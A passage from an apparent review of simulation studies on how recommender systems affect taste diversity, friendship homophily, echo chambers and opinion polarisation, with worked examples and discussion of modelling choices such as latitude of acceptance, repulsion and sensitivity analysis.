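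Switching off the recommender after those ten tracks would not restore the listener's earlier taste, because the chance of choosing jazz would still be 92%. If tastes were fixed, a better list would undo the damage immediately. Changing tastes also make it harder to decide whether a recommender has harmed anyone. Chaney and colleagues can compare users' choices with their true preferences, but this listener's true preference is now for jazz.

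Consumption records can't easily show whether a recommendation changed someone's taste or helped them discover something they were already likely to enjoy. If someone starts listening to opera after a recommendation, either could be true. Aridor and colleagues favour the second explanation for what looks like a broadening of preferences, and recommend that platforms ask users what they expect to enjoy before they try it.

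### Narrowing over time and narrowing compared with a baseline

More recent simulations use real purchase records and retrain the recommender as they run. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. A simulated customer buys from the recommended list with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer chooses from a separate set made up of 40% products popular with everyone, 40% products from their own history and 20% unfamiliar products. The feedback loop made individual customers' purchases more diverse but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Some recommenders made customers more alike and others did not, so the agreement among the three earlier models on this point does not extend to every algorithm.

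Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, added listening records from the music service Last.fm and followed the simulations over time. At the end of a run, the consumption of users with a higher adoption rate could again look more diverse. But at any fixed adoption rate, each person's diversity fell over the run, under every recommender and in both datasets. The researchers call the gain in diversity illusory.

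Following recommendations can make people's consumption more varied than it would otherwise be, even if it still narrows over time. Suppose a diversity score falls from 60 to 50 for people who rarely follow recommendations, and from 65 to 55 for people who often do. Neither group's consumption becomes steadily more varied, but the second group ends five points higher. In a simulation where nothing else differs, that gap is the effect of following recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues find that how often people follow recommendations mainly changes the level of diversity and has little influence on the trend. Their result resembles the one from 2014, in which both groups of MovieLens users narrowed and the followers narrowed less.

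The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. The MovieLens study compared the content of films. The 2025 simulations used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly each customer's purchases were spread over the products they had bought. Someone who buys cat food, cat litter and a cat toy once each gets the best possible score of 0. Someone who buys cat food three times and a novel once scores 0.25, which counts as less diverse. Also, when the simulated customers choose for themselves, 40% of their options come from their own history, so the rules produce some repetition even without a recommender.

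## Do friend recommendations add to the homophily people already have?

Friendship networks were homophilous long before link recommenders such as Facebook's "People you may know" list existed. To find out what recommenders add, a researcher must first know how people find friends without them. People choose friends who are like themselves, and they also meet the friends of their friends.

### How a small preference accumulates

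In *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, Kossinets and Watts (2009) measured both tendencies in 270 days of email among 30,396 students, academics and staff at a large American university. They treated two people as connected if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 6, with one point for each match in gender, age, status, field, year at the university and origin (American or foreign).

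Pairs with six matches were about 50 times as likely to form a new tie as pairs with none. Much of this difference came from which people already had mutual acquaintances or shared groups. Two people with a mutual acquaintance were about 30 times as likely to connect as two people one step further apart in the network. Among pairs with a mutual acquaintance, the most similar were only about four times as likely to connect as the least similar. Among people in the same groups, which the researchers inferred from bulk emails, similarity made almost no difference.

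Preference still mattered, because it had helped determine which people had mutual acquaintances. The most similar pairs were 14 times as likely as the least similar to acquire one. About 60% of new ties then formed between people who already had a mutual acquaintance, a process called triadic closure because it completes a triangle of three acquaintances. Kossinets and Watts speculate that even a weak preference for similar people grows into strong homophily over many rounds of this process, much as mild preferences produce segregated neighbourhoods in Schelling's model. They left the idea to be tested in simulations.

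Some arithmetic shows how the growth could work. Suppose a population consists of two equal camps, and people prefer their own camp by two to one, so that someone choosing between one candidate from each camp picks the like-minded one two times out of three. If they choose among strangers, two thirds of their friends will be like-minded. If they choose among friends of friends, the candidates are no longer evenly split. When a share *h* of everyone's friends are like-minded, the chance that a friend of a friend is like-minded is

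h² + (1 − h)²

because the two steps must either both stay within a camp or both cross over. For *h* = 2/3 this gives 56%. A two-to-one preference applied to those candidates produces new friends of whom 71% are like-minded. Those friends bring a slightly more one-sided set of candidates, which raises the figure to 74%, and so on.

The table shows where this process settles if people replace their friends gradually, never change camp, and find a given share of new friends through existing ones.

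| New friends found through friends | Like-minded friends, preference 1.5 to 1 | Like-minded friends, preference 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 67% |
| 60% | 62% | 71% |
| 90% | 63% | 78% |
| All | 63% | 100% |

A weak preference for similar friends has little cumulative effect. A two-to-one preference leads to complete segregation if people never befriend strangers, but not if even one in ten new friends comes from outside their circle. Kossinets and Watts likewise suggest that a few long-range ties may explain why real networks do not split into separate, uniform groups.

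The data cover one university and don't include race, income or political opinion, on which people may have stronger preferences for others like themselves. They do show that triadic closure is common in ordinary email, in an analysis that included no friend recommender.

### The adaptive voter model

In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies the opinion of a random neighbour, meaning another agent it is linked to. The adaptive voter model also lets agents change their links.

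1. The simulation picks one agent at random.
2. With probability *p*, that agent moves one of its links to a new, like-minded agent.
3. Otherwise, it adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour.

When *p* is 0.2, for example, agents change friends on one turn in five and are influenced by their friends on the other four. The run ends when no opinion can change any more, either because everyone agrees or because no links remain between agents who disagree.

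*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) compares two versions of the second rule. Under global rewiring, the new contact can be any like-minded agent in the network, which represents a user's free choice. Under local rewiring, the new contact must be a like-minded neighbour of a neighbour, which represents a platform that recommends friends of friends. If no such agent exists, the link stays unchanged.

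The main simulations have 100 agents with an average of four links each, and half start with each of the two opinions. The researchers ran every setting 500 times on each of three kinds of starting network. In a random network, links between agents are set by chance. In a small-world network, an agent's neighbours are often linked to each other. In a scale-free network, a few agents have far more links than the rest. Tests with 200 and 400 agents gave similar results.

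Veider and colleagues define an echo chamber as a group of at least two agents who all share one opinion and have no links to anyone outside. This is stricter than the usual meaning, since members of most real echo chambers know some outsiders. Agents with no links at all do not count.

| Rewiring | Typical end state |
|---|---|
| None | One group with one opinion |
| Global, frequent | Two groups of almost equal size, one for each opinion |
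| Local | Many small groups and many isolated agents |

After local rewiring, the most common echo chambers contained about 18 or 37 of the 100 agents in the random and scale-free networks, and about 8 in the small-world network. Under global rewiring, the population switched abruptly from one large group to two as *p* rose. Under local rewiring, the largest group shrank smoothly, and small groups broke away even when agents rarely rewired.

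This difference arises because a friend of a friend always belongs to the same connected group as the agent, so local rewiring can split a group but can never join two. A group of eight agents that loses its last outside link stays isolated for the rest of the run. An agent whose only neighbour moves the link elsewhere is also isolated, because it is no longer anyone's friend of a friend. Under global rewiring, any like-minded agent can still link to it, so breakaway groups can rejoin others that share their opinion.

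Local rewiring also kept the two opinions closer to an equal split at the end, because small groups settle on an opinion separately and both opinions survive somewhere. Veider and colleagues count this as higher polarisation. (Their conclusion describes the change in the balance of opinions the other way round from their results.)

Veider and colleagues measure homophily as the average share of an agent's neighbours who hold the same opinion. It approaches 100% under both kinds of rewiring, and it reaches 100% with no rewiring because all agents then agree. In this model, the friend-of-a-friend rule therefore adds fragmentation, but the like-minded friendships would have appeared without it.

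The researchers repeated the simulations with some rewired links going to agents of the opposite opinion, to separate the effect of preferring like-minded contacts from that of being limited to nearby ones. In the most extreme case, new contacts were as likely to disagree as to agree. Local rewiring still produced more echo chambers than global rewiring, along with many isolated agents. A good part of the fragmentation therefore comes from keeping links within the neighbourhood, regardless of whether agents prefer like-minded contacts.

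The low number of links probably exaggerates this effect. An agent with four links can lose its last outside contact in a few moves, and Veider and colleagues found fewer echo chambers when they raised the average to six or eight. Agents in the triple-filter model have about 20 friends, and many people on real platforms have hundreds. The researchers did not calibrate the model, so the group sizes of 8, 18 and 37 are not estimates for any actual network.

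### Is a friend of a friend the algorithm's doing?

Veider and colleagues attribute the whole difference between global and local rewiring to the platform. But nobody chooses friends from a complete list of like-minded people, and 60% of the new ties that Kossinets and Watts observed connected people with a mutual acquaintance. A simulated user without a recommender should therefore find most new friends locally too. Comparing "none" with "all" measures the total effect of triadic closure, much of which comes from people's ordinary habits.

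The size of the effect that a researcher would attribute to the software depends on how many friends people already find through friends. Using the arithmetic from the email study with a two-to-one preference for like-minded friends, going from no friends found through friends to all of them raises the share of like-minded friends by 33 points, from 67% to 100%. If people already find 60% of their friends that way and a recommender raises the figure to 90%, the share rises by 7 points, from 71% to 78%. With a preference of 1.5 to 1, the same change from 60% to 90% adds about one point. Both preferences are invented for illustration.

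One could also swap the labels. Before social media, most people could befriend only those they met through friends, neighbours or work, whereas online search is much closer to global rewiring. On this reading, the technology turns many small chambers into two large ones, and the shattered network describes life without it. Real platforms offer both friend recommendations and search, so which reading is closer would depend on the balance between them.

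The rule that new contacts must be like-minded is also ambiguous. The software might suggest only people who agree with the user, or it might suggest all sorts of people and the user might accept only those who agree. A counterfactual run without the recommender should remove the software's filtering but keep the user's own preference for like-minded contacts. The model cannot do this because it uses one rule for both.

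A fairer comparison would let agents find some new friends through existing friends in every run, with the share set from data such as the email study, and then add recommendations. It would also give agents a realistic number of contacts.

### Shared friends and shared opinions

A recommender can favour people who share the user's friends without using any information about their opinions. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated such a recommender in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, they explain that they varied how strongly recommendations depended on the number of common friends, and that a strong dependence created tight-knit communities. These communities could hold on to diverging opinions because their members met fewer outside views.

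The recommender first draws a group of agents together without anyone selecting them for agreement, and the members then become alike by influencing one another. Friend recommendations can therefore produce homophily in a population with no preference for similar people. Researchers who looked only for biased choices would miss this effect.

Santos and colleagues contrast new offline ties, which they say form largely through human decisions, with online ones, which recommenders mediate. Human decisions also favour friends of friends, so the same question about the baseline applies to their model.

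Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extend the 2021 recommender to opinions. The probability that the software suggests person *j* to user *i* is

P = ρ × H + (1 − ρ) × S

*H* is high when two people hold similar opinions, *S* is high when they share many friends, and ρ (rho) sets the weight of opinion. When ρ = 0, the recommender uses only shared friends, as in the 2021 model. The parameters β (beta) and η (eta) control how sharply it distinguishes between candidates by opinion and by shared friends, respectively. A little random noise gives everyone some chance of being suggested.

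Suppose there are two candidates, Carla and Deniz. Carla's opinion is one point away from the user's, and they have one friend in common. Deniz's opinion is four points away, but they have three friends in common. Leaving out the noise, *H* is proportional to distance^(−β) and *S* to (common friends)^η. If β and η are both 1, the odds are 4 to 1 for Carla under *H* and 3 to 1 for Deniz under *S*, so at ρ = 0.5 Carla's chance is 52.5%. If both are 3, the odds become 64 to 1 and 27 to 1. Carla's chance is then 75% at ρ = 0.75 and 27% at ρ = 0.25. When β and η are high, the software in effect chooses at random between the most like-minded candidate and the one with the most friends in common, picking the first with a probability close to ρ.

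Users accept every suggestion and drop one existing friend at random. Each user's opinion then changes according to the rule

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × friend's opinion)

The tanh function keeps each friend's pull between −1 and +1, so opinions stay between −10 and +10. Without the recommender, a connected network with these settings always ends in agreement on one side of zero. Any lasting disagreement therefore comes from how the recommender rearranges the network.

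Similarity of opinion and shared friends both caused polarisation once the software distinguished sharply enough between candidates. The network split into two groups of about equal size when opinion had the greater weight, and into one large majority and many small opposing communities when shared friends did. The adaptive voter model shows a similar contrast between global and local rewiring, although its agents copy opinions instead of averaging them, so the contrast does not depend on one particular rule of influence.

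The two models differ in how easily their networks fragment. In the 2026 recommender model of Dantas Franco and colleagues, the network stayed connected under sharper settings when the software favoured shared friends than when it favoured opinion. Veider and colleagues found that local rewiring fragments the network at low rates. Noise probably explains part of the difference, because it lets the recommender suggest an occasional stranger, which local rewiring never does.

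Dantas Franco and colleagues then kept the preference for similar opinions strong and added a mild dependence on shared friends, with η below 1. Opinions were least extreme when ρ was between about 0.5 and 0.75, and users in that range formed two camps that were still linked. When shared friends had more weight than opinion, everyone converged on one side. When ρ rose above 0.75, the camps drifted apart and became more extreme.

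The opinion rule explains why two linked camps can be more moderate than a population in full agreement. If everyone agrees, all friends push in the same direction and opinions settle at about 9.9 out of 10. If there are two mirror-image camps and 10% of each person's friends are in the other one, the opposing pushes partly cancel and opinions settle at about 7.9. With 20%, they settle at about 5.6. Shared friends help moderate opinions when they preserve such cross-camp links, but only if opponents pull people towards their own views. If people react against opponents instead, the same links could make opinions more extreme.

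The practical meaning again depends on which part of the formula represents people's behavior. Dantas Franco and colleagues attribute both parts to the software. But if the preference for similar opinions comes from users, a friend-of-a-friend recommender could make the network more cohesive than their choices alone would.

Earlier results on triadic closure are mixed, as Dantas Franco and colleagues note. Abebe and co-workers found that it reduced segregation, while Asikainen and co-workers found that it increased homophily. The difference may depend on how people choose among friends of friends. If two thirds of people's friends are like-minded, only 56% of their friends of friends are, so meeting them at random dilutes homophily. Homophily increases only if people apply their own preference again when they choose among them.

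### Whether networks or opinions divide first

Zhao and colleagues examined link recommenders by tracking the order in which opinions and links changed. They simulated 500 agents who each follow about 15 others, and measured over time how much links joined agents with similar opinions and how far the population's opinions had split into camps. In some runs opinions polarised before the network sorted by opinion, while in others the network sorted first, when opinions were still fairly close.

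Whether opinions or the network divides first depends strongly on how quickly agents change their opinions relative to their contacts. With random recommendations and a 2.5% chance per step of replacing a contact they disagreed with, opinions divided first when agents moved 5% of the way towards posts they broadly agreed with at each step. When they moved only 0.5% of the way, the network divided into like-minded groups first.

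Across 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs each, the recommender mattered most when the two habits were about equally strong. In those cases, recommending posts with similar opinions tended to make the network divide first, while recommending posts by people with many contacts in common more often led opinions to divide first. Agents follow only authors whose posts they find agreeable, whichever recommender is running, so this model, unlike the adaptive voter model, separates the user's preference from the software's selection.

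In a smaller test of 100 runs for each recommender, Zhao and colleagues compared shared-contact recommendations with random ones. Shared-contact recommendations produced 60% more closed triads, in which two of someone's contacts are also connected to each other, but the other overall measures hardly differed. As in the model of Veider and colleagues, the clearest effect was on the shape of the network.

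A divided network does not always lead to divided opinions. When the network divided first and agents wrote only original posts, nearly all runs still ended in consensus. When agents could also repost, a substantial share ended in polarisation. Someone who surveyed opinions halfway through one of these polarised runs would find them moderate and might conclude that the platform was not at fault, even though the follower network had already divided. All of these runs set the tolerance for disagreement at 0.45 on a scale two units wide. The researchers chose this value because the model can produce either outcome near it, so recommenders may matter less at other values.

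### Switching the recommender on early or late

In the timing experiment by Koley and Digrajkar, the software recommends posts instead of people, but it also changes the network because users can follow people whose posts they discover. The chance that a user follows someone is σ(−1 + 2 × similarity + engagement), where σ converts any number into a probability. With no earlier engagement, the chance is 73% for someone with identical interests and 27% for someone with nothing in common, so users have a built-in preference of almost three to one.

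Starting the recommender at step 10 instead of step 40 made users' contacts more likely to be connected to each other. (The abstract mistakenly states the opposite.) Koley and Digrajkar argue that users who spend the early period without recommendations form links between different clusters, and that these links persist after recommendations begin. They attribute 58% of the difference to this early network structure, 27% to the greater variety of content in circulation by step 40, and 15% to the direct effect of timing.

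The early group also received recommendations for longer than the late group, 40 steps versus 10, because every run lasted 50 steps. The gap between the groups might have narrowed if both had received 40 steps. In longer test runs, the main measures settled only after about step 80, so the comparison describes a platform that is still forming. The gap also fell from 10% to 7% in preliminary tests where posting rates varied more realistically between users.

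The researchers also switched off the preference for similar people while leaving the recommender on. Clustering fell almost to the level of a platform without recommendations. In this model, the recommender adds to homophily mainly by giving people more opportunities to act on a preference they already have, so its effect would be small in a population where that preference is weak.

The paper's summary of research on real platforms is less reliable than its simulations. It cites Holtz and co-workers for what happened when Reddit users lost their recommendations, but the title in its reference list describes a field experiment on Spotify. It cites Anderson and co-workers for a fall in content variety after Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, but that paper's title also names Spotify. The summary also states that these studies cannot establish causation, although field experiments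 are designed to do so.

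## Which modelling choices decide the result?

When agents post in the triple-filter model, raising the latitude of acceptance from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the outcome from disconnected clusters to a single consensus, with the rest of the model unchanged. A researcher who had started from 0.5 would have found no split to attribute to friends or algorithms. Several other choices matter as much, and modellers often have little evidence for preferring one value to another.

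### The latitude of acceptance

Older, simpler models explain the change. Jan Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) surveys two of them, which different groups proposed independently around 2000. In both, opinions lie on a line, and an agent responds only to opinions within a threshold ε (epsilon) of its own.

In the version by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, two randomly chosen agents meet. If their opinions *x* and *y* differ by less than ε, both move closer:

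new x = x + μ(y − x)

new y = y + μ(x − y)

The number μ (mu), between 0 and 0.5, sets how far two agents move towards each other. At 0.5, both move to the midpoint. Deffuant and colleagues found that high thresholds bring everyone towards an average opinion, while low thresholds leave several clusters. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, from *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, all agents move at the same time, each to the average of the opinions within its threshold, including its own.

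The triple-filter model resembles the first version with a μ of 0.05, although only the receiver moves.

A small example with the averaging rule shows why the threshold matters so much. Six agents start at −0.625, −0.375, −0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.625. The two halves remain mirror images, so the table shows only the three agents that start below zero.

| Round | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
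| Start | −0.625, −0.375, −0.125 | −0.625, −0.375, −0.125 |
| 1 | −0.500, −0.375, −0.125 | −0.375, −0.250, −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.438, −0.333, −0.125 | −0.156, −0.075, 0 |
| 3 | −0.385, −0.299, −0.111 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | −0.265, −0.265, −0.171 | |
| 5 | −0.234, −0.234, −0.234 | |

With a threshold of 0.3, each of the six agents starts within reach of its neighbours, and the two in the middle are only 0.25 apart. As the outer agents move inwards, more of them come within reach of the middle agents, and each middle agent shifts towards its own side. By round 4 the middle agents are 0.34 apart and can no longer influence each other. The population ends as two camps 0.47 apart. With a threshold of 0.5, agents on both sides influence the middle agents throughout, and all six agree after three rounds.

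In this example, the outcome switches abruptly from two camps at a threshold of 0.43 to consensus at 0.44. The switching point depends on where the six agents start, so it doesn't carry over to the triple-filter model. Testing that model only at 0.3 and 0.5 shows that a switch occurs between those values but doesn't locate it precisely.

In the triple-filter model's square attitude space, an agent near the centre accepts 7% of random items with the narrower latitude and 20% with the wider one. With the wider latitude, agents between two groups are much more likely to keep accepting posts from both, and so hold the population together, as the middle agents do in the example.

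Consensus doesn't remove the filter bubble, though. Every agent still rejects most items far from its attitude, and now all agents reject the same ones. Under the definitions used here, the whole population has become one echo chamber, which a researcher who only counts clusters would miss.

The triple-filter model also gives every agent the same latitude. In bounded-confidence models, a mixture of agents with wider and narrower latitudes can reach consensus even when neither type would do so alone. Measuring only a population's average latitude would therefore not be enough to predict whether it splits.

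### Attraction, repulsion and reinforcement

The latitude affects how far influence reaches, while changing the direction of influence can reverse the effect of the recommender. Mäs and Bischofberger (2015) showed this reversal by comparing models with different assumptions about how people respond to one another. Keijzer and Mäs (2022) set out the argument in more detail in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*.

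In models with reinforcement, contact between like-minded people makes them more extreme. One explanation is that people exchange arguments as well as positions. Suppose Ana knows three arguments for a ban on cars and one against. Ben also knows three for and the same one against, but two of his arguments in favour are new to Ana. If an opinion is the number of arguments for minus the number against, divided by the total, both start at 2/4, or 0.5. After they share everything they know, each has five arguments for and one against, and their opinions rise to 4/6, or 0.67. A recommender that connects like-minded people therefore increases polarisation in these models.

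In models with repulsive influence, a recommender that connects like-minded agents reduces polarisation, because it prevents the encounters with very different opinions that drive agents apart. Agents at the extremes mostly meet slightly less extreme agents, whose influence gradually moderates them.

Under purely assimilative influence, with bounded confidence, the recommender has a third effect. It preserves separate groups but doesn't push them further apart.

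A single formula can represent both assimilative and repulsive influence. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, use

new opinion = old opinion + α × (1 − γ × distance) × (sender's opinion − old opinion)

on a scale from 0 to 1. The parameter α (alpha) measures how persuasive a message is, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly its pull weakens with distance. When γ is above 1, influence turns negative beyond a distance of 1/γ. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 2, so that the turning point is 0.5. A receiver at 0.3 who hears from someone at 0.7 moves to 0.34. A receiver at 0.1 who hears from someone at 0.9 would move to −0.14, and the model stops it at 0, the end of the scale.

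Keijzer, Mäs and Flache first explored this formula with 50 agents and a recommender that lets each agent hear only from those with the closest opinions. They varied the size of that group and the opinion distance at which repulsion begins. When the group was small, this distance hardly mattered unless even slight disagreements repelled agents. When each agent could hear from about 80% of the others, the population reached consensus if repulsion began only at large distances, but split into two groups at opposite ends of the scale if it began at small ones. Removing the recommender could therefore be harmless or very harmful, depending on how much disagreement it takes to repel users.

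### A ranking of platforms that reverses

Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, tested how the direction of influence affects a comparison of platform designs. The simulation has 200 agents with opinions between −1 and +1. They move around a two-dimensional space, where they influence others nearby, and each also follows ten sources on a platform. Time spent on the platform replaces time spent with neighbours. The platform regularly replaces one of the ten sources, and Araújo compares three ways of choosing the new one:

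- A similarity platform favours sources with opinions close to the user's.
- A neutral platform ignores opinions.
- A controversy platform favours sources whose opinions are about 0.8 away from the user's.

With assimilative influence only, the neutral platform reduced fragmentation. Agents who moved slowly and had no platform ended up in about seven opinion clusters. Fixed random links that took up 20% to 30% of their attention reduced the number to about three and a half. The similarity platform kept the clusters apart, and agents saw little disagreement in their feeds.

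Araújo then changed how agents responded to disagreement. Opinions less than 0.3 away still attracted agents, those between 0.3 and 0.9 away had no effect, and those further away repelled them. This version also gave some agents much more influence than others, but removing that difference did not change the ranking. The final variance of opinions measures how far the population split, and reaches its maximum of 1 when half the agents are at each end of the scale.

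| Platform | Share of feed from the opposing camp, when camps are at ±0.6 | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 0.98 |
| Controversy | 99.8% | 0.89 |
| Similarity | 0.8% | 0.66 |

With repulsion added, the neutral platform becomes the most polarising design, although it was the least harmful under assimilative influence. Bounded confidence first gathers agents into two camps at about ±0.6. The camps are 1.2 apart, more than the repulsion distance of 0.9, so each message from the other camp pushes its receiver further out. The similarity platform reduces this effect by showing its users very few of these messages.

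The controversy platform doesn't rank first, because its preferred distance stays at 0.8 as the camps move apart. When the camps are at ±0.6, it shows agents almost only opponents, and the camps separate twice as fast as on the neutral platform. Near the ends of the scale, the camps are almost 2 apart, so an agent's own camp, at distance 0, is closer to the preferred 0.8 than the opposing camp is. The platform then shows agents mostly their own side, and the camps almost stop separating.

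The ranking stayed the same when the strength of repulsion and the distance at which it begins were varied, although the similarity and controversy platforms became hard to tell apart when repulsion began only at a distance of 1.3. Whether the ranking applies to any real platform depends on whether people are in fact repelled by distant opinions.

### Do people move away from opposing views?

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache looked for repulsion in two experiments with Dutch participants recruited through Facebook. They advertised to people interested in politics, because repulsion should be easiest to find among people with strong opinions. In the first, 199 participants used a slider to give their opinions before and after reading posts on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals.

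People's opinions moved towards the posts, but by a smaller share of the distance when the post was further from their own view. The estimated distance beyond which they moved away instead was about 80% of the scale, or 73% in a repeat measurement a week later. The evidence for this movement away was too weak to rule out chance. In the second experiment, 272 people read posts written by participants in the first, and their opinions changed no more than those of a control group who read nothing.

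These estimates imply much less repulsion than Araújo's model assumes. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, only 4% of random pairs differ by more than 80% of its length. Araújo's repulsion distance is 0.9 on a scale two units long, or 45% of the length, and 30% of random pairs differ by more than that. The two camps at ±0.6 are 60% of the scale apart, so under the experimental estimate they would weakly attract each other.

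Keijzer, Mäs and Flache ran their simulation with the estimates from the first experiment, drawing new values for each encounter to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates. Across 10,000 runs, agents who could hear from more of the population ended up less polarised. Repulsive encounters were too rare to outweigh the pull towards agreement, so with these estimates a recommender that narrows contact increases polarisation.

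The formula leaves out reinforcement. If like-minded contacts also make people more extreme, small groups would polarise more than the simulation predicts, which would strengthen the conclusion. A finding about wording could weaken it. In the first experiment, the fitted model predicted that the most right-wing participants would move away from any post framed in terms of harm and fairness, however close the post was to their own position. The simulation leaves out this effect, which was no longer detectable a week later. If it does last outside the laboratory, repulsion could be common even among people whose positions are quite close.

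Other evidence is also divided, as Araújo notes. In laboratory experiments in 2016, Takács, Flache and Mäs found little sign of repulsion. In 2025, Tang, Snijders and Flache found support for it in data tracking adolescents' friendships over time, but the opinion they studied was taste in clothing. The same data gave little support to bounded confidence, the assumption that most simulations in this field rely on.

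### Choices that look like details

How sharply acceptance falls with distance can matter as much as the latitude of acceptance. Suppose two clusters in the triple-filter model are 0.7 apart and the latitude is 0.3. With the baseline exponent of 20, an agent accepts about one in 23 million posts from the other cluster. With an exponent of 2, it accepts 16%, and if half its friends are in each cluster, roughly one in seven of the posts it accepts comes from the other cluster. These posts would draw the clusters together. A modeller who chooses a sharp boundary for convenience therefore makes lasting division much more likely.

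At a given latitude, an agent accepts a smaller share of items when the model has more attitude dimensions. On a line from −1 to +1, an agent in the middle with a latitude of 0.3 accepts 30% of random items. In a square it accepts 7%, and in a cube 1.4%. To accept 30% in the square, it would need a latitude of 0.62. A latitude measured for one political question therefore can't be used unchanged in a model with two.

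In other models, extra dimensions bring people together. Keijzer and Mäs use Robert Axelrod's model, in which agents have several cultural features and can influence each other if they share at least one. With 15 possible values per feature, two random agents have a 7% chance of sharing something if there is one feature, 29% if there are five and 50% if there are ten. In the triple-filter model, an added issue instead gives agents another way to be far apart. Which model is more realistic depends on whether people who share one interest, such as a football club, will listen to each other on unrelated issues, such as taxes.

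Memory capacity mostly affects how fast agents' opinions change. In the triple-filter model, an agent with a memory of 100 items would move one hundredth of the way towards each accepted item instead of one twentieth. Without posting, it would renew its memory about seven times in a run of 10,000 steps, compared with 36 times in the baseline. This is similar to changing μ in the basic bounded-confidence model, which according to Lorenz's survey affects only how long convergence takes. A larger memory doesn't help old posts crowd out new ones, because each item stays in memory five times longer but is only a fifth as likely to be chosen for any given post.

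A very small memory could still change the outcome because it makes attitudes less stable. An average of five items fluctuates twice as much as an average of twenty, so agents are more likely to cross the gap between two clusters.

The ratio of posts to recommendations affects how much the recommender appears to contribute to filter bubbles. Agents in the triple-filter model get about twenty posts for every recommended item. Once agents posted, adding the recommender changed the average distance to sharers by only 0.002, probably in part because of this imbalance. If each agent posted once every twenty steps, it would receive as many recommendations as posts, and the recommender could have a larger effect. Published models seldom take this ratio from data, although platforms could measure it easily.

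The number of people who hear each message also matters. Keijzer and Mäs compared agents who spoke to one contact at a time with agents who addressed all their contacts at once, as people do on social media. They placed 100 agents on a grid, each linked to its eight nearest neighbours, and ran Axelrod's model 200 times for each setting. Addressing everyone at once left more disagreement between neighbours. A single message can move several people in the same direction, away from a neighbour who didn't accept it, and that neighbour may then have nothing in common with any of them. When agents speak to one contact at a time, the neighbour has a chance to win people back between messages. The gap between the two settings widened as agents more strongly preferred similar contacts, until division was so common that it could hardly increase. In the triple-filter model, agents post to all their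 friends at once, which probably contributes to its disconnected clusters.

The starting distribution can decide the outcome by itself. In the example with six agents, a threshold of 0.5 produced consensus because two agents started near the middle. If those two start at −0.3 and 0.3 instead, they are 0.6 apart, too far to influence each other, and the population ends in two camps at −0.43 and 0.43. Many simulations start with opinions spread evenly or drawn from a bell curve, so some agents always start near the middle. A model of an already divided society needs a different starting distribution.

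The length of a run can change which platform looks worst. In a simplified version of the model, Araújo derives how long two camps take to move from ±0.6 to the ends of the scale. With 60% of agents' attention on the platform, this takes about 2 units of time on the neutral platform and about 850 on the similarity platform. The simulations ran for 80 units. In the simplified version, both platforms eventually produce the same extreme division, so the similarity platform only delays it. Someone who stopped the run very early would rank the controversy platform as the worst. Keijzer and Mäs similarly warn that in reinforcement models, polarisation can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

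### Finding out which choices matter

Repeated runs have to show that a difference is larger than chance before a researcher can say that a modelling choice matters. In Araújo's main comparison, the variance under the similarity platform had a standard deviation of 0.10 across 24 runs, so chance doesn't explain the gap of 0.32 to the neutral platform. When the platform replaced sources more slowly, the variance reached 0.87 under the similarity platform and 0.91 under the controversy platform, with 12 runs each. That gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is too small to establish which platform produces more variance.

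Researchers usually then change one choice at a time while keeping the others at their baseline. This takes few runs and is easy to interpret, but it can miss interactions between choices. As a small illustration, the table gives the number of camps the six agents form by the end for two thresholds and two starting positions of the middle agents.

| Threshold | Middle agents start at ±0.125 | Middle agents start at ±0.3 |
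|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If the top left cell is the baseline, raising the threshold reduces the number of camps to one, and moving the middle agents changes nothing. Making both changes together gives two camps, so at a threshold of 0.5 the number of camps depends on the starting positions. A researcher who made the changes only one at a time would conclude that the threshold matters and the starting positions don't, and would wrongly predict one camp when both change.

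Variance-based global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the choices together and dividing the variation in the results among them. The main share of a choice is

S = variance of the average result for each value of the choice / total variance

The four results in the table are 2, 2, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.1875. They average 2 at a threshold of 0.3 and 1.5 at a threshold of 0.5. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, so the threshold's main share of the variance is one third. The averages for the starting positions are also 1.5 and 2, so their main share is one third too. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the two choices. The total effect of a choice is its main share plus its interactions, which is two thirds for each choice here. A modeller can safely ignore a choice only if its total effect is close to zero.

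These shares depend on the range of values the researcher considers plausible. If the two thresholds had been 0.3 and 0.43, every cell would contain a 2 and neither choice would appear to matter. Random differences between runs also add to the total variance, so the researcher has to average several runs at each setting or count chance as a separate source of variance.

The main drawback of a variance-based design is the number of simulations. Changing seven choices one at a time takes eight settings, including the baseline. In a standard variance-based design, the number of settings is the base sample size, often about 1,000, multiplied by the number of choices plus two. Seven choices therefore need 9,000 settings, or 270,000 simulations if each setting is run 30 times. This is feasible for models with a few hundred agents and simple rules.

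The models discussed so far differ widely in how thoroughly their makers tested them.

| Model | Runs per setting | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Geschke and colleagues | 1 in the published results table | News source and social setting, in twelve scenarios |
| Törnberg, 2026 version | 30 in the test of filtering | Numbers of agents and communities, separately from the main comparison |
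| Chueca Del Cerro | 100 | Three switches, in all eight combinations |
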